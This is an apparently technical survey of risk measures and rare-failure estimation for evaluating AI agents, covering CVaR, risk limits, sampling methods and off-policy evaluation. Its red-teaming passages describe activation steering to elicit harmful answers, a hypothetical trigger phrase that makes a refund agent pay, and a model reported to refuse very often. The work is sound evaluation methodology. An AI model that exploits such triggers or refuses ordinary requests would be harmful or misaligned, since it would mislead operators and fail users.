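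Without such grounds, the evaluator may have only a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes several rules for this situation. Γ-maximin picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility over the range. If the chance per step could be from 1% to 5%, the minimum is −3.4 for the cautious policy and −6.2 for the aggressive one, so Γ-maximin picks the cautious policy. E-admissibility is more permissive. It allows any option that is best for at least one value in the range, so here it allows both policies. CVaR can serve as a stress test for errors in the probabilities, as the previous section explained, but a range based on evidence about the actual environment is easier to defend than the fixed factor of 20 built into 5% CVaR.

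### Risk attitude as a separate ingredient

The most fundamental objection to expected utility applies even when the utilities and probabilities are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it just as much as the first but wants to be sure of at least one. Expected utility theory has to describe both people as getting less value from the second cup than from the first.

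Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function *r* to describe the second person. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, **risk-weighted expected utility** is

$$\text{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{outcome at least as good as } i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The worst outcome counts in full, and each improvement on it counts according to the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements count for less. Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with utilities of 1, 4, 6 and 7, whose probabilities are 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, but its risk-weighted value with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is

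$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 = 3.10$$

so a person with this risk function should take the stable job.

For this choice of *r*, a policy's value is also the average result of the worse of two independent runs, which is 0.33 for the cautious policy and −1.18 for the aggressive one. Dividing the weighted score by 1 + *k* gives a risk-weighted expected utility whose risk function rises steadily up to *p* = 0.95 and more steeply after that. Buchak's arguments therefore support weighted scores, but not limits at which the verdict changes abruptly. They also don't support ranking policies by CVaR alone, because CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that Buchak requires *r* to be strictly increasing so that an improvement in any possible outcome makes a gamble better.

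Rabin's calibration theorem, from 2000, suggests that a curved utility function can't plausibly explain caution about small bets. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth. Rabin showed that they must then also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, which is absurdly cautious. This problem matters less to an operator whose concern is a few very large losses.

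The Allais paradox is a more direct challenge. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With *u* as the utility of each amount in millions, these preferences require

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

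which is impossible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, lists three possible responses. One can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. A redescription might say that winning nothing is worse for someone who gave up a certain million, because they will regret it. Buchak rejects expected utility theory. The redescription has some appeal for people, but an operator deciding how much risk to accept from a refund agent probably doesn't need to include regret.

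### Contradictions over time

The most serious objection to separate risk terms is that they can make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose a large order arrives on half of all days. The agent can ship it uninsured, with a 4% chance of losing 100, or pay 60 for full insurance.

| 5% CVaR | Uninsured | Insured |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning, before any order | 40 | 60 |
| After an order arrives | 80 | 60 |

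An agent that minimizes CVaR plans in the morning to ship uninsured but buys insurance as soon as an order arrives, even though its morning plan already accounted for that possibility. A weighted score can reverse in the same way at a more plausible insurance price. With *k* = 0.2 and insurance at 15, the weighted loss in the morning is 10 without insurance and 10.5 with it, but after an order arrives it is 20 without insurance and 18 with it. Limits can also reverse the decision. A 3% limit on the chance of losing 100 would allow the uninsured plan in the morning, when the chance is 2%, but forbid it after an order arrives, when the chance is 4%.

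The agent can also have a reason to avoid free information. If it must decide in the morning, its CVaR is 40. If it can wait to see whether an order comes, it will buy insurance whenever one does, so its CVaR in the morning is 60. By its own standard, it should accept up to 20 points of extra loss to be prevented from waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both problems among the standard objections to theories that reject the axioms of expected utility. Buchak replies that none of the arguments shows that only expected-utility maximizers are rational.

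A risk measure is **time consistent** if an option that looks no riskier than another in every possible later situation also looks no riskier now. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure that depends only on the distribution of the final loss must be entropic, with plain expected loss as a limiting case. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two periods are enough. The result strongly favours expected utility, because ranking policies by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by expected exponential utility.

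Beiglböck and colleagues also describe a solution, which lets the measure depend on when uncertainty is resolved as well as on the final distribution. An agent can then calculate CVaR at the last step and work backwards, taking the CVaR of the later CVaRs. In the insurance example, the uninsured plan scores 80 both before and after the order arrives, so the agent always insures. But the resulting score no longer has a simple meaning. For the uninsured plan it is twice the ordinary CVaR of 40, while for the cautious policy it is 35.5, slightly below the ordinary figure of 37.6.

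An evaluator who compares fixed policies before deployment can mostly avoid these problems by applying the risk measure once, to the total loss from a whole run. The contradictions arise when the agent replans using the same measure, or when an operator reapplies a whole-run limit at each step. The chosen policy may also need to account for what happened earlier in the run. In a four-step example from *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), the average reward in the worst runs is 0.5 for every policy that ignores this history and 0.75 for one that uses it.

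### Who sets the limits, and on what basis

Duffey treats limits as decisions for the institution that deploys the system rather than as objective truths. A small change in payoffs can change whether a policy meets a limit. In the modified example, the aggressive policy's fourth-worst outcome is −40.1, just below the constraint of −40. Raising its normal payoff from 1.3 to 1.34 brings this outcome to −39.98 and cuts the violation probability from 7.8% to 5.9%. The policy would therefore fail a 6% limit before the change and meet it afterwards. Sampling error can also change the verdict. The cautious policy's exact violation probability is 2%, but Duffey's simulation estimated it at 2.035%, so the policy would fail a 2% limit on the estimate. An evaluator should therefore report how the verdict changes over a range of limits.

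The user may also have a claim to set the system's risk attitude. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts the risk attitudes of a traveller who arrives at the airport three hours before a flight and one who arrives an hour before. If people value their risk attitudes for their own sake, an agent should act roughly as its user would, but if those attitudes are only a means to good outcomes, an agent that delivers good outcomes needn't copy them. The argument for matching the user's attitude is more convincing when the user bears the losses than when other people do.

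If nobody specifies an attitude to risk, the model's choices reflect its own tendencies. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. On average, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the study treats as risk neutral. Most other recent models were also close to risk neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was cautious enough to refuse very often. The study used only even odds, so its results don't show how the models treat a small chance of a severe loss.

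Limits that each company sets for itself can also miss risks shared across companies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents built on the same model can fail together, so regulators can't secure financial stability one institution at a time.

Aviation regulators have published numerical limits on the probability of failures for decades. European and American guidance for large aircraft says that a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Less severe failures have looser limits. According to the European guidance, serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a total limit of one in ten million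 per flight hour. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them.

An AI agent seldom has an accident record on which to base such a calculation, but its operator can still use the same method of setting a total risk limit and dividing it up. How strict a limit is depends on its unit as well as its number. A limit of a 2% chance of violation per run, for example, allows an average of 20 violations a day if the agent does 1,000 runs a day.

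Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates chemical plants and other hazardous sites, uses an upper and a lower limit on risk. Its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that a yearly risk of death is generally unacceptable above one in 1,000 for workers and above one in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these limits, the company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

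This arrangement makes the exact position of a limit less important. Suppose an operator sets an upper limit of 10% on violation probability and a lower limit of 0.1%, and both policies fall between these limits. Switching from the aggressive policy to the cautious one gives up 1.56 points per run and prevents 0.058 violations, or about 27 points for each violation prevented. The operator should choose the cautious policy unless 27 points is grossly disproportionate to the harm a violation does.

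## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of runs

To check a policy against a limit on violation probability or CVaR, an evaluator first has to estimate those figures. The cautious and aggressive policies were simple enough to calculate them exactly. For a real agent, the evaluator may have only a few hundred or a few thousand runs, and the worst outcomes may not occur in any of them.

### What a clean record supports

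Suppose a policy fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the **rule of three**. If each run is one action and the agent takes a million actions a day, even a long clean record leaves room for many failures:

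| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Some systems are much busier than that. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once per million messages happens 2,500 times a day.

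Evaluators can use the rule to decide how many runs a test needs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, plans a few hundred runs for each condition where the goal is to show a damage rate below 1%. A weaker claim needs fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number is 59.

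The rule fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks 30 times each and never fails. If failure depends mostly on the task, the evaluator has closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found counts of this kind in zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. An evaluator can't use any of these counts directly as *n* in the formula. A published "0%" with no denominator is even less informative, since it may be a small number rounded down.

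The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a simulator that makes bad outcomes too rare will produce a bound that is too low. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, and warns that these bounds rest on assumptions that audits don't test.

### When some runs fail

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** extends the same reasoning to any number of failures *k*. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would be just improbable enough to rule out, and its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would be. With confidence 1 − γ, and *B*⁻¹ for the quantile function of the beta distribution, the limits are

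$$p_{\text{low}} = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right)$$

If a system fails ten times in 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 0.048% to 0.184%, so the true rate could be about half or almost twice the observed 0.1%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, but its printed upper limit is ten times too small.

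The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it is slightly wider than necessary. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting agents after changes, uses it to prove that an agent below the required pass rate will seldom pass. But in practice the framework uses the Wilson interval, whose coverage is only approximately 95%.

Each failure adds substantially to the number of runs needed. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, with a one-sided 95% bound, an evaluator needs:

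| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

The table applies only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. Starting with 299 runs and extending the test to 473 if one fails breaks this condition, although *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs in this adaptive way to save effort. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 runs and another 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the total risk of a wrong pass is 7.6%. Allowing each stage an error of 2.5% would fix this, but the first stage would then require 368 clean runs.

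Comparing two agents takes fewer runs if both face the same situations. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same faults for each version of its interface and looks at the cases where only one version led to damage. Suppose two agents each face the same 1,000 faults. Both cause damage in 20 cases, only the first does in 12, and only the second does in 2. If the results are treated as separate samples, the totals are 32 and 22 failures, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 17% of the time. Among the 14 cases where only one agent caused damage, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only 1.3% of the time.

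### Why CVaR estimates are noisier

For large samples, the standard error of a CVaR estimated from recorded runs is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{SD}\big(\max(L-\text{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The factor 1/α comes from dividing the total tail loss by α*n* runs instead of *n*. For example, the agent described earlier gains 10 in 95% of runs, loses 4 in 4.5% and loses 1,000 in 0.5%. In 10,000 runs, an evaluator expects about 50 losses of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7. Each one moves the mean by 0.1 and the 1% CVaR by 10. The standard error is therefore 0.7 for the mean and 70 for the CVaR, whose true value is 502.

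The noise in CVaR comes from losses that vary widely within the tail, so CVaR isn't noisier than the mean for every policy. The original aggressive policy's worst losses all lie between 43.6 and 50, so its 5% CVaR has a slightly smaller standard error than its mean.

A worse problem is that a small sample may contain no rare failures. With 100 runs, the agent above has a 61% chance of never losing 1,000, and the evaluator would then usually report a 1% CVaR of 4. Duffey uses bootstrap intervals by default, which come from repeatedly resampling the recorded runs. Resampling can't produce a loss that no run contained, so a typical bootstrap interval here would extend from 4 to 4. The rule of three reflects the uncertainty better, since 100 runs without a larger loss are consistent with a 3% chance of one. Such losses would fill the whole 1% tail, so if the largest possible loss is 1,000, the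 CVaR could be as high as 1,000.

### Stratified sampling

An evaluator who knows which cases are dangerous can test them more often than they occur. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, estimates the failure rate in each, and weights the estimates by the groups' shares *W*ₕ of real use:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

For a fixed number of runs, **Neyman allocation** (1934) minimizes the error by giving each group runs in proportion to *W*ₕσₕ, where σₕ is the standard deviation of outcomes within the group.

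Suppose 2% of refund requests are for large sums, and the agent mishandles 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.11%. With 10,000 runs sampled at random from all requests, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.033 percentage points. Neyman allocation assigns 31% of the 10,000 runs to large requests and reduces the standard error to 0.014 points, which would take about 55,000 runs with random sampling.

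The method requires accurate group shares, a way to draw cases from each group, and each group's σₕ, which the evaluator has to estimate from a small pilot. If the pilot finds no failures among ordinary requests, their estimated σₕ is zero and the formula allocates no further runs to them, although they cause about a tenth of all failures.

### Importance sampling

**Importance sampling** makes failures more common by changing the system, then corrects for the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model produces response *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the probability under an altered model, called the proposal, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

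$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where the *k* responses come from the altered model. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 under the real model and 0.2 under the proposal, each appearance counts as 0.0005 of a failure. An evaluator who sees it 100 times in 500 samples estimates the rate as 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001.

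The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the real model can. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single sample would be enough, but building such a proposal is generally intractable.

Angell and colleagues approximate it by steering the model. They compare its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to its activations while it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they also mix the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words.

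Testing one answer per question isn't enough to estimate rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴ with 500.

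That comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 samples produced no harmful answer. Some of the paper's estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too small to check with that many samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a language model to classify answers as harmful.

A poor proposal can produce a wrong estimate with no visible sign of error. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal produces the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in a million samples. An evaluator with 500 samples will almost certainly see only the first kind and report about half the true rate. If the second kind does appear once, its weight is 50 and the estimate is about 0.1, a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

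For an agent with many turns, the weight is the product of the ratios at every turn. The probabilities of the customer's replies cancel if the same simulated customer talks to both versions, but the model's ratios remain. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 turns gives a weight of about a million. Angell and colleagues give the formula for conversations but leave testing it to future work.

### Splitting promising runs

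Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts more effort into runs that seem likely to fail. Liu and colleagues pause a batch of responses at several checkpoints and group them by how likely each seems to become harmful. They then copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

For example, suppose 100 partial responses start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look dangerous. The method could continue 50 copies drawn from those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the copies from the dangerous-looking pair and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

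Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, so a bad grouping wastes samples but doesn't shift the average result. An evaluator can also reuse the same samples with a different definition of failure. To use the method on an agent, an evaluator would have to copy both the text and the environment, including any files or database records the agent had changed.

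*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also breaks a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event becomes manageable when split into six stages, with a tenth of the surviving samples reaching each one. The paper aims to estimate probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so gives an estimate of zero. It also proposes proper scoring rules for comparing such estimates. The Brier score is nearly useless for this, because reporting 10⁻⁹ for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ worsens the expected score by only 10⁻¹⁰.

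### Extrapolating from the worst cases observed

The methods so far estimate failure rates on test cases. A deployed system will face many more cases, and some will be worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the worst test cases to these worse deployment cases.

They define a query's **elicitation probability** *p* as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be positive even if the first few responses are all harmless. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assume that among the most dangerous queries

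$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this straight line for the broad class of distributions whose tails follow the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. With invented numbers:

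| Query | Elicitation probability | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 (observed) | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Worst in 1,000 (observed) | 0.001 | 3 |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0056 | 2.25 |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.021 | 1.69 |

The factor here is 0.75. The forecasts also give the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*) over all queries. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, it is 63%.

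Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores.

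The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Users who adapt to the model break this assumption. Even rewording a request can greatly change the risk. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, without trying to defeat any safeguards, one request's estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19. The method also assumes that the trend continues in a straight line, which the experiments tested over at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion requires the line to hold over six orders of magnitude.

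### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, searches for inputs that make a system fail. If 40 of 1,000 search attempts succeed, the 4% is the search's success rate, not the agent's failure rate in normal use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't bound the failure rate as the rule of three does, since that rule requires independent runs from the conditions of actual use.

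A discovered failure can be important even if its estimated frequency is tiny. Suppose a strange phrase always makes the refund agent pay, and ordinary customers would use it once in a billion requests. Once someone posts the phrase online, that estimate no longer applies, because people can use the phrase deliberately. Frequency estimates suit accidental failures, but for deliberate attacks it is more useful to know how much effort an attacker needs.

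Forecasts can also make the search for failures more efficient. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. They chose the more productive option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Tail-Influence Sampling

Most of these methods estimate how often failures happen. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates CVaR, here the average return in the worst fraction α of runs (higher returns are better). It examines which steps of a run an evaluator should sample most if the evaluator can start from any step and sample what happens next.

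In their example, a run returns 0 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 with probability 0.88. The worst 10% consists of all the zeros and enough of the 0.5s to fill the remaining 6%, so the CVaR is 0.06 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.3. The earlier minimization formula for CVaR, rewritten for returns, gives the same answer from the average shortfall below the cutoff *q*, which is 0.5:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = q - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(q-X,\,0)]}{\alpha} = 0.5 - \frac{0.04 \times 0.5}{0.1} = 0.3$$

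Small errors in the probabilities leave the cutoff at 0.5, so any error in the CVaR comes from the shortfall. The method traces that error back to individual steps:

1. **Pilot.** The evaluator draws the same small number of outcomes from every step and builds a rough model of complete runs.
2. **Influence score.** For each pilot outcome, the evaluator calculates how much it would move the estimated CVaR. In the simplest case, a step occurs at most once per run and the whole return arrives at the end. The effect is then the chance of reaching the step, times the amount by which this outcome changes the expected shortfall, divided by −α. If a step recurs, the evaluator adds up its effects. The step's score σ is the standard deviation of these effects over its pilot outcomes.
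3. **Allocation.** Each step gets a share of the remaining budget in proportion to its score, plus a small equal share as a precaution. This is Neyman allocation with influence in place of ordinary variability.
4. **Fresh samples.** The evaluator discards the pilot and estimates CVaR from new outcomes only. The pilot still counts towards the budget.
5. **Safety anchor.** In the anchored version, each step's share is the average of its influence-based share and a share based on how often runs visit it.

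If each step has score σ and receives a share *w* of the *N* samples, the mean squared error is approximately the sum of σ²/(*wN*) over the steps. For two steps with scores of 1 and 3, an equal split gives 20/*N* and a split proportional to the scores gives 16/*N*. The gain is much larger in an example constructed by Bourigault and colleagues, where runs visit ten steps equally often and the steps' rewards have the same mean and variance. Only one step can produce a return below the cutoff, and putting nearly all the samples on it cuts the error to a tenth of that from an equal split.

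The anchor is necessary because a pilot can miss the outcome that matters. In this construction, the dangerous step returns 0 one time in ten, so a pilot of 20 draws contains no 0s 12% of the time. The step then looks harmless and gets few further samples. With the anchor, every step gets at least half the share of samples that either rule would give it, so the leading error is at most twice that of the better rule.

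### Where the method helped

CliffWalking is a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff. In this environment, with the same total number of sampled steps, Tail-Influence Sampling had a mean squared error 41% lower than sampling by estimated visit frequency and 76% lower than using complete runs. Its typical error was therefore about half as large as with complete runs.

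The tests on language models used short review workflows. In the MMLU-Pro tests, a model answered a multiple-choice question and reviewed its answer up to five times. Each prompt contained only the latest answer and confidence, so 91 prompts per question covered every situation. Without the anchor, the method was less accurate than equal sampling for two of six models, with errors 1.38 and 1.77 times as large. Adding the anchor reduced both ratios to about 0.06.

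The anchored version also beat a similar method based on influence on the mean in 23 of the 24 settings that used a score giving confident mistakes almost no credit. With a score based on the Brier score, it was clearly better in 11 of 18 settings, and the other seven showed no clear difference.

On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports, the anchored method had 2.4 to 3.4 times lower error than complete runs for Phi-4-mini in workflows of six calls with the largest budget tested. But for Qwen3-4B, complete runs had about half the error of the anchored method. Sampling by influence on the mean did as well or better for both models.

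All the language-model tests sampled from recorded response probabilities, so they don't show how the method performs on live agents. To use the method, the evaluator must be able to restore the environment to any chosen step, which may be possible in a sandbox but usually isn't in production. The method also needs a limited set of situations. An agent that carries a long transcript from step to step rarely faces the same prompt twice, so the evaluator would have to sample far more distributions and could reuse the results less often.

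### When failures are rarer than the tail level

The FinQA result has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose the best possible return is *x*\*, and the chance of getting anything less is below α. The worst α of runs then contains every failure, plus some perfect runs. Bourigault and colleagues show that in this case

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

so CVaR moves exactly with the mean. In the example with returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, the chance of less than 1 is 12%. At α = 20%, the formula gives (0.92 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.6, and every change of 0.01 in the mean changes the CVaR by 0.05. At α = 10% the formula doesn't apply, because the tail is too small to contain all the failures.

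When it does apply, the samples that best estimate the mean also best estimate CVaR, and the influence on the mean is easier to learn from a pilot. Bourigault and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the two sets of influence scores after the pilot and using the tail-based method only if they differ enough. This rule chose the better method, or one not clearly worse, in 141 of 148 cases. In four of the other seven, failures were so rare that the pilot misrepresented them.

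The formula also affects the choice of α. If two policies have the same best outcome and both fail less often than α, CVaR ranks them as the mean does. This is why a one-in-100 chance of losing 100 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 had the same 5% CVaR in an earlier example. Lowering α to 0.5% separates them, with CVaRs of 100 and 200, but an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the larger loss at least once.

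## Estimating outcomes from logs and simulators

The methods in the previous section require running the policy in the real world, which may be too expensive or dangerous if its mistakes cost real money. An evaluator can instead estimate a new policy's results from a log of an earlier policy's actions (**off-policy evaluation**) or run the new policy in a simulator.

### What a log leaves out

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this as the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observable. The refused refund claims in the first section have the same problem.

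Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 600, and 30 of them default. The default rate among all applicants could be as low as 3%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, or as high as 43%, if none would have.

Testing a new scoring model on the 600 accepted applicants overstates how well it will perform, because these are the applicants the old model considered least risky. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out this bias in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. They had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which few researchers have. If the lender in the example approves 40 of the 400 applicants it would have rejected, chosen at random, and 8 default, each of the 40 represents ten people. The estimate is then 30 + 80 = 110 defaults among 1,000 applicants, or 11%. To get this estimate, the lender takes on about six more defaults than 40 ordinary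 loans would have produced.

Without random approvals, the evaluator has to assume that the recorded data explain the old decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues describe applicants whom staff reject because of a court judgment missing from the model's data. The rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with identical records, and reweighting the records can't correct for that. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results for such cases. To get a single estimate, it assumes that no hidden information affected the decisions and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

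### Inverse-propensity weighting

If the old policy chose its actions partly at random and the log records the probabilities, the evaluator can correct for the difference between the policies. Let β(*a*|*x*) be the probability that the old policy took action *a* in case *x*, known as the propensity, and π(*a*|*x*) the probability that the new one would. Weighting each logged utility by π/β gives

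$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\beta(a|x)}\,u(x,a)\right] = \sum_a \beta(a|x)\,\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\beta(a|x)}\,u(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(x,a)]$$

This is the importance sampling of the previous section, applied to actions.

Suppose the refund agent's log holds 1,000 similar requests, of which 90% are valid. The old policy paid 10% of them at random and passed the rest to a human. The new policy would pay 80%. Each logged payment gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each handover gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22.

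| Outcome | Utility | Cases in the log | Weight | Estimated share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a valid claim | +10 | 90 | 8 | 72% |
| Passes to a human | −4 | 900 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Pays an invalid claim | −40 | 10 | 8 | 8% |

The estimated utility is 0.72 × 10 − 0.20 × 4 − 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 per request, compared with −3.1 for the old policy.

The estimate depends heavily on the 100 payments, and becomes much less reliable if the old policy paid more rarely:

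| Share the old policy paid | Weight of each payment | Standard error with 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 8 | 1.26 |
| 1% | 80 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 12.6 |

The estimate is correct on average in every row. But in the last row, 37% of logs would contain no payments. The evaluator would then estimate −0.8, and nothing in the data would show that anything was wrong. If the old policy never paid, weighting can't recover the answer no matter how long the log is.

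A **doubly robust** estimator reduces the noise by predicting each outcome with a model and applying the weights only to the model's errors. It remains correct on average if the propensities are right, even when the model is wrong. In the refund example, even a perfect model of the average utility of each action lowers the standard error only from 1.26 to 1.20, because most of the noise comes from whether a particular claim is valid.

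### From the mean to the tail

The weights also give an estimate of the whole outcome distribution, as the last column of the refund table shows. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the probability of a utility of at most *t* as

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{u_i \le t\}$$

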